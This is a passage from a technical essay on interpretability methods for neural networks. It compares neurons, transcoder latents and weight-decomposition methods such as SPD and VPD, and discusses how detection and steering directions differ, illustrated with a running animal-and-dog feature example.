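
That figure may not carry over to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the experiment left untouched one block that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models, the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons. The larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Neuron circuits could therefore become harder to read as models grow, even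 though they use a smaller share of the neurons.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They count a latent as a copy if its encoder is similar to a neuron's input direction and its decoder is similar to the same neuron's output direction, with both cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7. In transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, copies made up 6–37% of the latents in late layers but 58–83% of the activations. Copies were much rarer in early layers.

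To see which latents were reproducible, they trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random seeds.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur in the second run | Recurring latents that copy a neuron | Share of recurring latents that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
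| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

In transcoders of every size but the largest, most recurring latents were copies of neurons. The million-latent transcoder had only 22,000 recurring latents, slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activations separately). The recurring latents' share of all activations fell from 30% in the smallest transcoder to 14% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that SAEs trained on MLP outputs learn fewer copies of neurons.

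If the other latents were real units of the layer, we would expect training to find them more reliably. In one kind of transcoder, they had typically turned only partway from their random starting directions (median cosine similarity 0.48), while the copies had turned almost completely away from theirs. But the starting point affects the copies too. When the encoders started at neuron directions instead, the share of latents with an encoder similar to some neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster, so it can keep neuron directions that it doesn't reach from a random start.

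Transcoders may still contain something that neurons lack. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the phrase it was supposed to detect, while the best neuron did so for almost none. It isn't clear whether the model uses such phrases as units or whether the transcoder learned them because they are common in text. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that once a trained linear map had corrected the neurons' combined output, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though the neurons had higher reconstruction error. Some of what transcoders add may therefore not affect the model's behaviour.

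### Do neurons have one meaning?

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata now disputes this reading. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of units had one main job, again counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many odd combinations seem to develop step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also withdraws an influential example of superposition, a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to be spread across several dog neurons, because no later neuron reads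 that combination.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on whether one studies its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but both times the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test is easy to pass, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

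The results also depend on how one treats weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as interpretable as transcoder latents when they looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable across the full range of activations. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they barely affect the output. Tigges and colleagues' experiment supports that condition for one model, but inneratom-ai's results suggest that weaker activations matter more in others. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen threshold. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

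*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats polysemantic neurons as one of two obstacles to reading a model's weights. The other is that components communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart, so large weights can connect components that never interact on real text. This second obstacle would remain even with perfect units.

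### One direction, many neurons

Even neurons that each have a clear meaning may be the wrong units for describing what later layers use. In the example of ten neurons that compute a square, the nonlinearity makes the neurons canonical, but the next layer uses only their weighted sum. A list of the ten neurons, each responsible for one bend in the curve, would be accurate but would omit that the layer computes $x^2$.

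Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because compressing them everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, it would remove one reason for neurons to be polysemantic. It wouldn't answer the objection about the square, which applies even if the ten neurons do nothing else.

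Real models have similar cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons in one layer account for much of the model's ability to add, and they write into a shared low-dimensional space. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer rather than a single dedicated neuron. Transcoder latents that combine two to four neurons correspond to "red" more cleanly. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts.

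Neurons can be useful without being the right units for every computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### Neurons for animals and dogs

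Every neuron has its own weights and threshold, so a layer can contain the units of either dictionary or units that belong to neither. The table gives the activations of five possible neurons.

| Neuron | On a cat | On a dog | Matching latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)$ | 1 | 1 | parent in $\{p, c\}$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot x)$ | 1 | 0 | parent in $\{p, m\}$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)$ | 0 | 1 | $c$ or $m$ |
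| $\mathrm{ReLU}((p + c) \cdot x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | $c$ or $m$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}((p + c) \cdot x)$ | 1 | 2 | none |

We also need the output weights to tell apart the two neurons that fire only on dogs. If such a neuron writes $c$, it corresponds to the child latent, and if it writes $p + c$, it corresponds to the merged one. A layer could also have one neuron that writes $p$ for every animal and another that writes $p + c$ for dogs. The layer would then add the animal direction $p$ twice for a dog, which neither dictionary describes.

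Methods that keep only strong activations can misread the last neuron in the table. With a cut-off between 1 and 2, the neuron would look like a dog detector, although it also responds to every other animal.

A network's size may affect which units it learns. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but an SAE's sparsity penalty can't be the cause because it happens in the network itself. The larger network resembles the parent-plus-child dictionary if it also has a general neuron that fires on every car, and something like the merged dictionary if that neuron doesn't fire on cars that have their own neurons.

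A transcoder that copies these neurons may not preserve the distinction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the copies typically fired only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. The copies may leave out weak activations, but a copy of an "animal" neuron could also fail to fire on dogs because another latent covers dogs instead. To tell which has happened, a researcher would have to check whether the missing activations are weak or are concentrated on particular subcategories, such as dogs.

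## Decomposing weights instead of activations

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs through a mechanism the layer doesn't have, and a single neuron can be too small a unit to capture a computation spread across many neurons. Some researchers therefore divide up the weights. The weights and the nonlinearities between them determine everything a network computes, so parts that add up to the original weights together make up the network itself.

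In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) divide a network's weights into parts that meet three requirements. The parts must sum to the network's weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part must be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single part. A list of neurons would meet the first requirement, but Braun and colleagues consider it an unnecessarily long description made of polysemantic units. Their parts can instead spread over many neurons and several layers. For example, if one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

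The simplest part of a weight matrix has rank one and the form $uv^{\top}$. It measures how much of the direction $v$ its input contains and outputs that much of the direction $u$. Splitting the weights therefore also gives a way to split the activations, as Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, points out. In the running example, we can ask whether separate parts of a matrix read the parent direction $p$ and the child's addition $c$.

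### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into parts. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the $k$ highest-ranked parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two other loss terms make all the parts add up to the original weights and push the active parts towards low rank.

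APD is expensive because each part is as large as the whole network. It also requires researchers to choose $k$ in advance, and gradients can misjudge a part's importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method (SPD) that uses only rank-one parts and tests directly whether the network can do without them. A small trained function gives each part an importance $g_i$ between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then runs the network with the weights

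$$W' = \sum_i m_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad m_i = g_i + (1 - g_i)\,r_i,$$

where each $r_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays in place, and a part with importance 0 can be present to any degree. The loss penalises changes in the output, any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights, and the importances themselves. SPD can therefore call a part unimportant only if removing a random share of it does little harm.

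Researchers have tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they largely know. One network compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, so each column of its weight matrix should be one part of the decomposition. Another computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | five parts, about 10% too small | five parts of the right size |
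| The same, with an identity matrix in the middle | wrong parts | five parts, plus two for the identity matrix |
| 100 functions, input weights | 100 parts | 100 parts |
| 100 functions, output weights | 100 parts | one block made of 50 parts |

The identity matrix is a good test for feature splitting. A transcoder that reproduces it can keep adding narrower latents for particular inputs, but the number of parts can't grow this way when they must sum to a matrix of rank two. If we cut one part in half, for instance, the network needs both halves whenever it needed the whole, so the importance penalty doubles.

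The output weights of the network with 100 functions are less reassuring. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand what the right answer was, and they now believe that APD's 100 parts resulted from a poor choice of $k$. SPD also produced about 100 parts when the importance penalty was too high. They later traced most of this spurious splitting to code that allowed slightly negative masks. Even the preferred SPD answer determines only the block as a whole, because its 50 parts are always active together and can point along any set of directions that adds up to the same matrix.

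### Removing parts in any combination

A decomposition can be useless even if the network still works when we remove all the unneeded parts at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For each input in the dataset, they invent a part that produces the right output on that input and declare it important only there. They then add one more part, important on no input, that makes the total equal the original weights. The network needs only one part at a time, but the parts form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works.

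The solution is to require that the output stay the same no matter which unneeded parts we remove or how much of each. The lookup table fails this test because any unneeded parts that remain interfere with the one in use. The same requirement should discourage a method from splitting a general mechanism into many narrow versions. If several versions remain on an input that supposedly needs only one, their summed output is too large and points in the wrong direction.

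Random masks test this only on average, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained with them could fail badly for particular combinations. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging masks and trains the parts to withstand them.

VPD also has a new simplicity penalty, because rank-one parts sometimes did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether they read a positive or a negative value. The penalty on a part grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which the network needs it. One part needed on half the inputs is therefore penalized more than two parts each needed on a quarter of them.

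### Parts for animals and dogs

The toy networks above contain no parent and child features, so the following is a calculation from the definitions and not an experimental result. Take the input weights of the earlier layer with one neuron for animals and one for dogs:

$$W = e_1 p^{\top} + e_2 c^{\top},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the directions for the inputs to the two neurons. Its two terms are the separate parts. The network needs only the first on a cat and both on a dog, or 0.30 parts per input on average.

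Suppose we try to merge them by keeping $e_1p^{\top}$ for other animals and giving dogs their own part, $(e_1 + e_2)c^{\top}$, which drives both neurons. These parts sum to $W$ plus an extra $e_1c^{\top}$, so we add a correction part, $-e_1c^{\top}$. On a dog, the result is right if we remove both the animal part and the correction. But if we remove only the correction, the animal neuron receives 2 instead of 1, so this version fails the removal test. Random masks give an average squared error of 1/6 at that neuron, while the worst mask gives an error of 1.

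But we can also build the correction into the animal part:

$$W = e_1(p - c)^{\top} + (e_1 + e_2)\,c^{\top}.$$

This sum is exact, and it corresponds to the change from $\{p, c\}$ to the merged dictionary $\{p, m\}$. On a dog, the animal part reads $1 - 1 = 0$, so removing any share of it changes nothing. The network now needs 0.25 parts per input. The penalty on frequently used parts also favours this version, because the animal part is important on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. On the running example's data, the requirements on the parts therefore favour merging, as an SAE's loss does.

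Merging does less damage here than in a transcoder. The two neurons remain, and with all parts in place the layer computes exactly what it did before merging, even on inputs outside the data. But the description is still misleading, because someone who looks only at the important parts would conclude that the network doesn't use its animal part on dogs.

More varied data can change the result. If the strength of the animal component varies independently among dogs, the part that reads $p - c$ no longer reads zero, so removing it changes the output. The network then needs both parts to process dogs in either version.

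| Data | Parts needed, separate | Parts needed, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child always equally strong | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Strengths vary independently | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strengths vary, and $c$ also occurs alone on 1% of inputs | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The tie in the middle row extends to every intermediate version, with parts $e_1(p - \delta c)^{\top}$ and $(e_2 + \delta e_1)c^{\top}$ for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so the three demands don't determine the parts. The separate parts would meet the demands better only if the child's direction sometimes occurred without the parent, but a child feature by definition never occurs without its parent. If strength varies only slightly, there may not even be a tie, because training can trade a small error for one fewer important part.

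In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers said that VPD should, in theory, be able to separate two circuits that are both active on many tokens, but not if the network always uses them at the same time. The calculation suggests that the problem is broader, because merging a parent and child can still score better than separating them, even though the parent often occurs without the child.

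### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allotted 38,912 rank-one parts to its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the parts, 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 with only the important parts.

Many parts had recognisable roles. For instance, one part of a query matrix and one part of a key matrix together account for much of one layer's attention to recent tokens, across several attention heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention. The researchers also changed a single part's output, and the model began to complete emoticons such as ":)" with a surprised face instead. They chose this example because it suited the method, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked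 better than their edit.

Another result supports the claim that the parts describe the model's own mechanism. Transcoders trained on the model's output did well on the kind of input they were trained with, but their errors were 3 to 20 times larger when the researchers switched each transcoder's input between the original activations and ones altered by earlier transcoders. They seem to have partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, although the best transcoders beat it in the conditions they were trained for.

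The result closest to a unique answer is the number of parts VPD uses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original allotment, or about 19,500 to 156,000 parts. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (This count is lower than 9,972 because it includes only parts active at least once per million tokens.) Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't simply fill its capacity with ever narrower parts.

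But a stable count doesn't mean that VPD finds the same parts each time. To look for splitting, the researchers checked how often a unit in a small decomposition matched more than one unit in a large one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions as a match. This was true of 57% of latents in the smaller of two transcoders but only 2.7% of parts in the smallest VPD run. However, VPD parts from different runs were not very similar, so many may have had no match rather than exactly one, which makes the low figure less convincing as evidence against splitting.

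Comparing runs with different random seeds shows this most clearly. For each unit in one run, the researchers found the most similar unit in another and averaged the similarities across units.

| Units compared | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
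| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |

The figure for whole parts looks especially low because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. It is still far above the 0.01 for untrained parts, but as with SAEs trained only on the output, the disagreement between runs is evidence against a single correct set of parts.

The runs may disagree because many parts belong to larger blocks, within which the choice of directions is arbitrary. If so, grouping parts that tend to be important together should make the runs agree, but it raised the similarity only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned the grouping carefully, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. They doubt that a single correct set of mechanisms exists, and suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions.

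The trained parts also don't fully meet the removal requirement, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps.

Even a correct decomposition may fail a test of perfect robustness, however. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. A search that can remove exactly the circuits whose noise is negative could therefore change the output. To limit this, the evaluation uses the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so the search has to find systematic faults. How much robustness to require remains an open question, and without an answer the removal test can't define one correct set of parts.

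### Do the weights determine the parts?

The choice of penalties can also change which parts the method finds. In the earlier two-neuron network that computes the absolute value of $x$, the next layer adds the neurons' outputs, so its weights form the single row $(1, 1)$. This row can be one rank-one part that reads the sum, or two parts that read one neuron each, with one needed for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. Both versions use one part per input, so SPD's importance penalty doesn't distinguish between them. VPD's additional penalty favours two parts, because each is important only half the time. A researcher who wants the direction the next layer uses would prefer the single part. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of how simple a part is, and that they settled on this penalty largely by trial and error.

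The choice of data also matters, because whether a part is needed depends on the input. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use this to look only for the parts that process chosen inputs, such as code in the web-styling language CSS, and leave everything else to one large remainder. They report that the resulting circuits are reproducible, so agreement between runs may be easier to achieve for a narrow task than for a whole model.

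Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that nothing in the weights shows which one the model uses. This clearly applies to the requirement that the parts sum to the weights, since both versions of the animal and dog parts meet it. It applies less to VPD as a whole, because the removal test also depends on the data and the model's output. But the calculation above shows that this extra information can leave a tie or favour merging.

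Their own method connects each part to a feature of the activations. A sparse encoder like an SAE's determines which features are present, and each feature switches one rank-one part on or off. They train the method to reconstruct both the activations and the weight matrix's output, but don't require the parts to sum to the weights or pass the removal test. When Cao and colleagues added those two requirements to a transcoder, results got worse on most of their measures.

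They compared the methods on one weight matrix in each of three models. For a given part, a language model had to pick which of five texts did not belong, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. With parts from their method, it succeeded 62% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 57% on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% and 22% for VPD. Editing the weights with VPD's parts was no more precise than editing them with randomly chosen parts.

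These results cast doubt on whether VPD works on larger models, at least without further tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend adjusting the importance penalty and the learning rates for each model, while Cao and colleagues used the same settings for all three. But a version that adjusted the penalty automatically did not change Cao and colleagues' conclusions.

Better scores for interpretability and editing don't remove the ambiguity. A sparse dictionary of activations now determines when each part is active, so the choice between $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$ again depends on how that dictionary is trained. Cao and colleagues trained theirs with a Matryoshka loss, which favours a general "animal" feature whether or not the weights process animals as a group.

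## When many components read the same activations

A rank-one weight part reads one direction of the activation vector, but many matrices in a model read the same vector. In GPT-2 Small, a vector halfway through the model has six layers after it, containing 72 attention heads and 18,432 neurons, and then the output layer. Each neuron has its own input weights. A head reads the vector through three matrices, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it moves from them. The output layer uses the unembedding matrix.

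Several different descriptions of how a model uses an activation vector may be correct. One neuron may read $p$ and another $p - c$, so a single feature for one neuron can be a mixture for the other.

### Detecting a feature and changing it

A reader's weights give the direction it detects, which may differ from the direction we would add to the activation vector to change the same feature. We change one latent alone by adding that latent's own direction. To detect it alone, we need a direction whose dot product with the activation vector gives that latent's activation regardless of the other latent's activation.

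| Latent | Direction that changes it alone | Direction that detects it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parent in $\{p, c\}$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Child in $\{p, c\}$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Parent in $\{p, m\}$ | $p$ | $p - c$ |
| Merged latent in $\{p, m\}$ | $m = p + c$ | $c$ |

The two directions coincide in the parent-plus-child dictionary, because $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, but are 45 degrees apart in the merged dictionary. Because $c$ appears twice in the last column, a neuron that reads $c$ could match either the child or the merged latent in the earlier table of neurons.

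In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) call the two directions the feature vector and the readout vector. They write that a perfect linear readout requires perpendicular feature vectors, but the merged dictionary shows that linear independence is enough. Under superposition, the feature vectors are not even linearly independent, and a linear readout of one feature generally picks up some noise from others.

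*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists measuring a concept and intervening on it as separate senses in which a concept can be linear, and notes that Park and colleagues unify them by choosing a suitable way to measure angles. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the resulting map from one kind of direction to the other. The map doesn't help us choose a dictionary, because we have to decide which features are independent before we can use it. If we measure angles so that $p$ and $m$ count as perpendicular, the map takes $p$ to $p - c$ and $m$ to $c$, as in the table. With ordinary angles, it takes $p$ and $c$ to themselves.

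Detecting and changing come apart in real models too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the concept, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors within each group. If the two groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear detector is

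$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

which gives less weight to directions that vary for other reasons. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between this detector and $\Delta\mu$, adjusting the strength of steering so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Steering favoured directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction for steering was less stable and depended on the layer, the texts and the way of intervening.

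They also used linear maps to transfer directions between models. Transferred detectors kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than detectors did in 11 of 12 pairs of models, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance, so this is only a tendency.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented from real names perfectly. Yet a direction that detected invented names had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that made the model decline to answer. Steering along another detecting direction, the difference between average activations, made the model invent answers more often. By contrast,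 a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model would wrap its answer in code fences.

The invented names are weaker evidence than they seem, because noticing an unknown name and declining to answer could be two different features. The two detecting directions are more useful evidence, because both detected invented names almost perfectly yet were nearly perpendicular to each other (cosine similarity 0.11). Detecting the names well therefore doesn't show that a direction is the one later components read. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that detecting directions often work for steering, but it also gives a case where the steering direction can't be recovered from the detecting one.

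### Counting connections over the whole graph

Since the components reading the activations differ, one option is to choose the dictionary that makes them simplest as a group. Earlier we compared edge counts for two neurons at a time, but a layer can contain all three kinds: neuron A responds only to $p$, B responds only to $c$, and C responds to $p$ only when $c$ is absent, with weights of 1 on $p$ and −1 on $c$. As before, we count an edge wherever a neuron's weight on a latent is not zero.

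| Reader | Weights on $p$ and $c$ | Weights on $p$ and $m$ | Connections, $\{p, c\}$ | Connections, $\{p, m\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | | | 2 | 3 |
| All three | | | 4 | 4 |

A and B together give the same totals as before, but adding C makes the count a tie. With $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ neurons of each kind, the totals are

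$$n_A + n_B + 2n_C \quad \text{for } \{p, c\}, \qquad 2n_A + n_B + n_C \quad \text{for } \{p, m\}.$$

The parent-plus-child dictionary has fewer connections exactly when $n_A > n_C$. The number of type B dog detectors doesn't affect this comparison. A neuron that uses both directions in some other proportion, such as the earlier reader $2p + 3c$, doesn't affect it either, because it needs two connections with either dictionary.

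No third dictionary can bring the total below four connections. In two dimensions, a reader needs only one connection if its weights are perpendicular to one of the two latent directions. A, B and C read three different directions, so at most two of them can meet this condition, and at least one needs two connections. The pair $\{c, m\}$ also reaches four, but it represents a cat as $m - c$, which needs a negative activation.

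Changing what we count can break the tie. If we count only connections from latents that are active on a given input, the average is 0.60 for $\{p, c\}$ and 0.50 for $\{p, m\}$, as we would expect from the earlier per-input inequality. If we add up the sizes of the weights, the totals are equal with $m$ at its natural length, but merging gives the smaller total, 3.41 against 4, if we rescale $m$ to length one. Comparing total connections therefore takes every reader into account, but the result depends on the mix of readers and on how we measure the connections.

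### When sparse readers fix the latents

Counting connections can pick out a single set of latents, by a theorem in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022). The theorem applies to many tasks that share one set of latents, where each task reads only a few of them. In a network, each reader can be treated as a task. Suppose that the true latents have activations $z$ and that a reader computes $Wz$. Suppose also that another set of latents, $\hat{z}$, lets every reader compute the same output with no more connections on average. Then, under certain conditions, $\hat{z}$ must be the same as $z$ apart from order and scale.

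The proof has two steps. The first shows that if there are enough different readers, agreement on all their outputs forces $z = L\hat{z}$ for some invertible matrix $L$, and each reader's weights become $WL$. The second shows that mixing latents adds connections, because any reader that used either of two old latents will normally need a connection to a new latent that combines them. The number of connections can stay as low as before only if no column of $L$ mixes latents, so $L$ can only reorder and rescale them.

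The theorem doesn't require the latents to be independent, so it is more promising for parent and child features than results that assume every combination of features occurs. Lachapelle and colleagues tested a practical version on pictures of coloured shapes that varied in six ways, including floor colour, object size and orientation. The method recovered the six factors even when they were strongly correlated, and did much better than a standard alternative that assumes independence.

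Four conditions matter most here, and the example meets three of them:

- **The latents must vary enough.** There must be as many inputs with linearly independent codes as there are latents. A cat and a dog have the codes $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which is enough.
- **The readers must differ enough.** There must be as many linearly independent sets of reader weights as latents. A and B provide two.
- **Each latent must have readers that ignore it.** Together, these readers must use every other latent. A uses the parent without the child, and B uses the child without the parent.
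- **The weights must not cancel exactly.** Among readers that use the same latents, the weights must vary so that no fixed combination of them is zero with positive probability.

C breaks the last condition because its weights, 1 and −1, sum to exactly zero, which removes its connection to $m$. If neurons of this type had varied weights, such as 1 and −0.8 or 1 and −1.2, they would need two connections in either dictionary, and the count would favour $\{p, c\}$ because of A. On the example's data, weights of 1 and −1.2 give the same ReLU output as 1 and −1, so a small difference in weights that never affects the neuron's output can determine which dictionary is correct.

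The argument also works in reverse. If neurons of type A had small, varied weights on $c$, they would need two connections either way, and exact neurons of type C would favour merging. Using the theorem to decide which latents are real therefore requires knowing which weights are exactly zero.

Lachapelle and colleagues give an example in which three readers each add up a different pair of three latents. A matrix that mixes all three latents still leaves each reader with two connections, so counting connections doesn't reveal the mixing. Real networks also have a finite number of readers, so the same problem could occur, but it should be rare with thousands of varied neurons.

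### Do real readers meet the conditions?

Superposition is a more serious problem. If $D$ is the matrix of latent directions, a reader with input weights $w$ has the weights $w^{\top}D$ on the latents. In GPT-2 Small, $w$ has 768 entries, so no more than 768 sets of reader weights can be linearly independent, however many neurons there are. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents therefore can't meet the second condition. Its directions also overlap slightly, so a neuron that effectively ignores a feature will still have a small weight on it, and researchers have to choose a cut-off below which a connection doesn't count.

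It is also unclear whether networks have the right mix of readers for a parent and child. A dog detector can read $c$ alone and ignore the parent, or it can read $p + c$ with a threshold, like the equivalent neuron described earlier. Little in ordinary training favours the first option. The common penalty on squared weights doesn't encourage sparse readers, and in Lachapelle and colleagues' regression tests, it worked equally well on the true latents and on a rotated version of them.

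One early experiment suggests that a single layer's attention may come closer to meeting the conditions than the whole model does. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes training two dictionaries on the same activation vectors in GPT-2 Small, one for queries and one for keys. They were trained to reproduce where the heads attend, so they could leave out everything else. Each began with 2,400 latents, most of which died.

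| Layer | Live query latents | Live key latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

All these numbers are below 768, so superposition isn't necessarily an obstacle. The researchers could also remove more than 99.9% of the possible connections between query and key latents and still reproduce the attention patterns accurately. Many of those connections involved dead latents, which the researchers suspected better training would have reduced, but they could remove 80–90% of the connections even among live latents. If the low counts are even roughly right, most of what an activation vector contains is irrelevant to the attention heads in any one layer, and the same vector requires one dictionary when it supplies queries and another when it supplies keys.

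### What attention heads read

A neuron reads one vector at a time, but an attention head compares two. Leaving aside scaling and information about position, its attention score for the vectors $x$ and $x'$ at two positions is

$$x^{\top}W_{QK}\,x' = \sum_{i,j} z_i\,z'_j\;\big(a_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,a_j\big),$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the $a_i$ are the latents' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of latents.

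The choice of dictionary matters more for an attention head than for a neuron. A head that attends from any animal to any other has $W_{QK} = pp^{\top}$. It needs one pair of latents with $\{p, c\}$, but all four pairs with $\{p, m\}$. A head that matches animals other than dogs has $W_{QK} = (p - c)(p - c)^{\top}$, and needs four pairs with $\{p, c\}$ but one with $\{p, m\}$. A head that matches dogs has $W_{QK} = cc^{\top}$ and needs one pair with either dictionary. The three heads together need six pairs with each dictionary, so this count can also result in a tie.

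In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues used this formula with SAE latents to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asked the model whether a banana is yellow, the pair of latents for "yellow" and "banana" increased attention in one group of heads and decreased it in another. The pair for "red" and "banana" had the opposite effects. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

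A single head can also use several pairs of latents at once. In a sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", the latent for "Mary" interacted with one for the word after "Mary", and latents for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Interactions between these two groups were weak, which suggests that the same heads make two separate comparisons.

These results depend on the SAE. With a merged dictionary, the head that attends from any animal to any other would appear to match "dog" with "dog" whenever both positions mention dogs. The score would be correct, but the explanation would hide that the head doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

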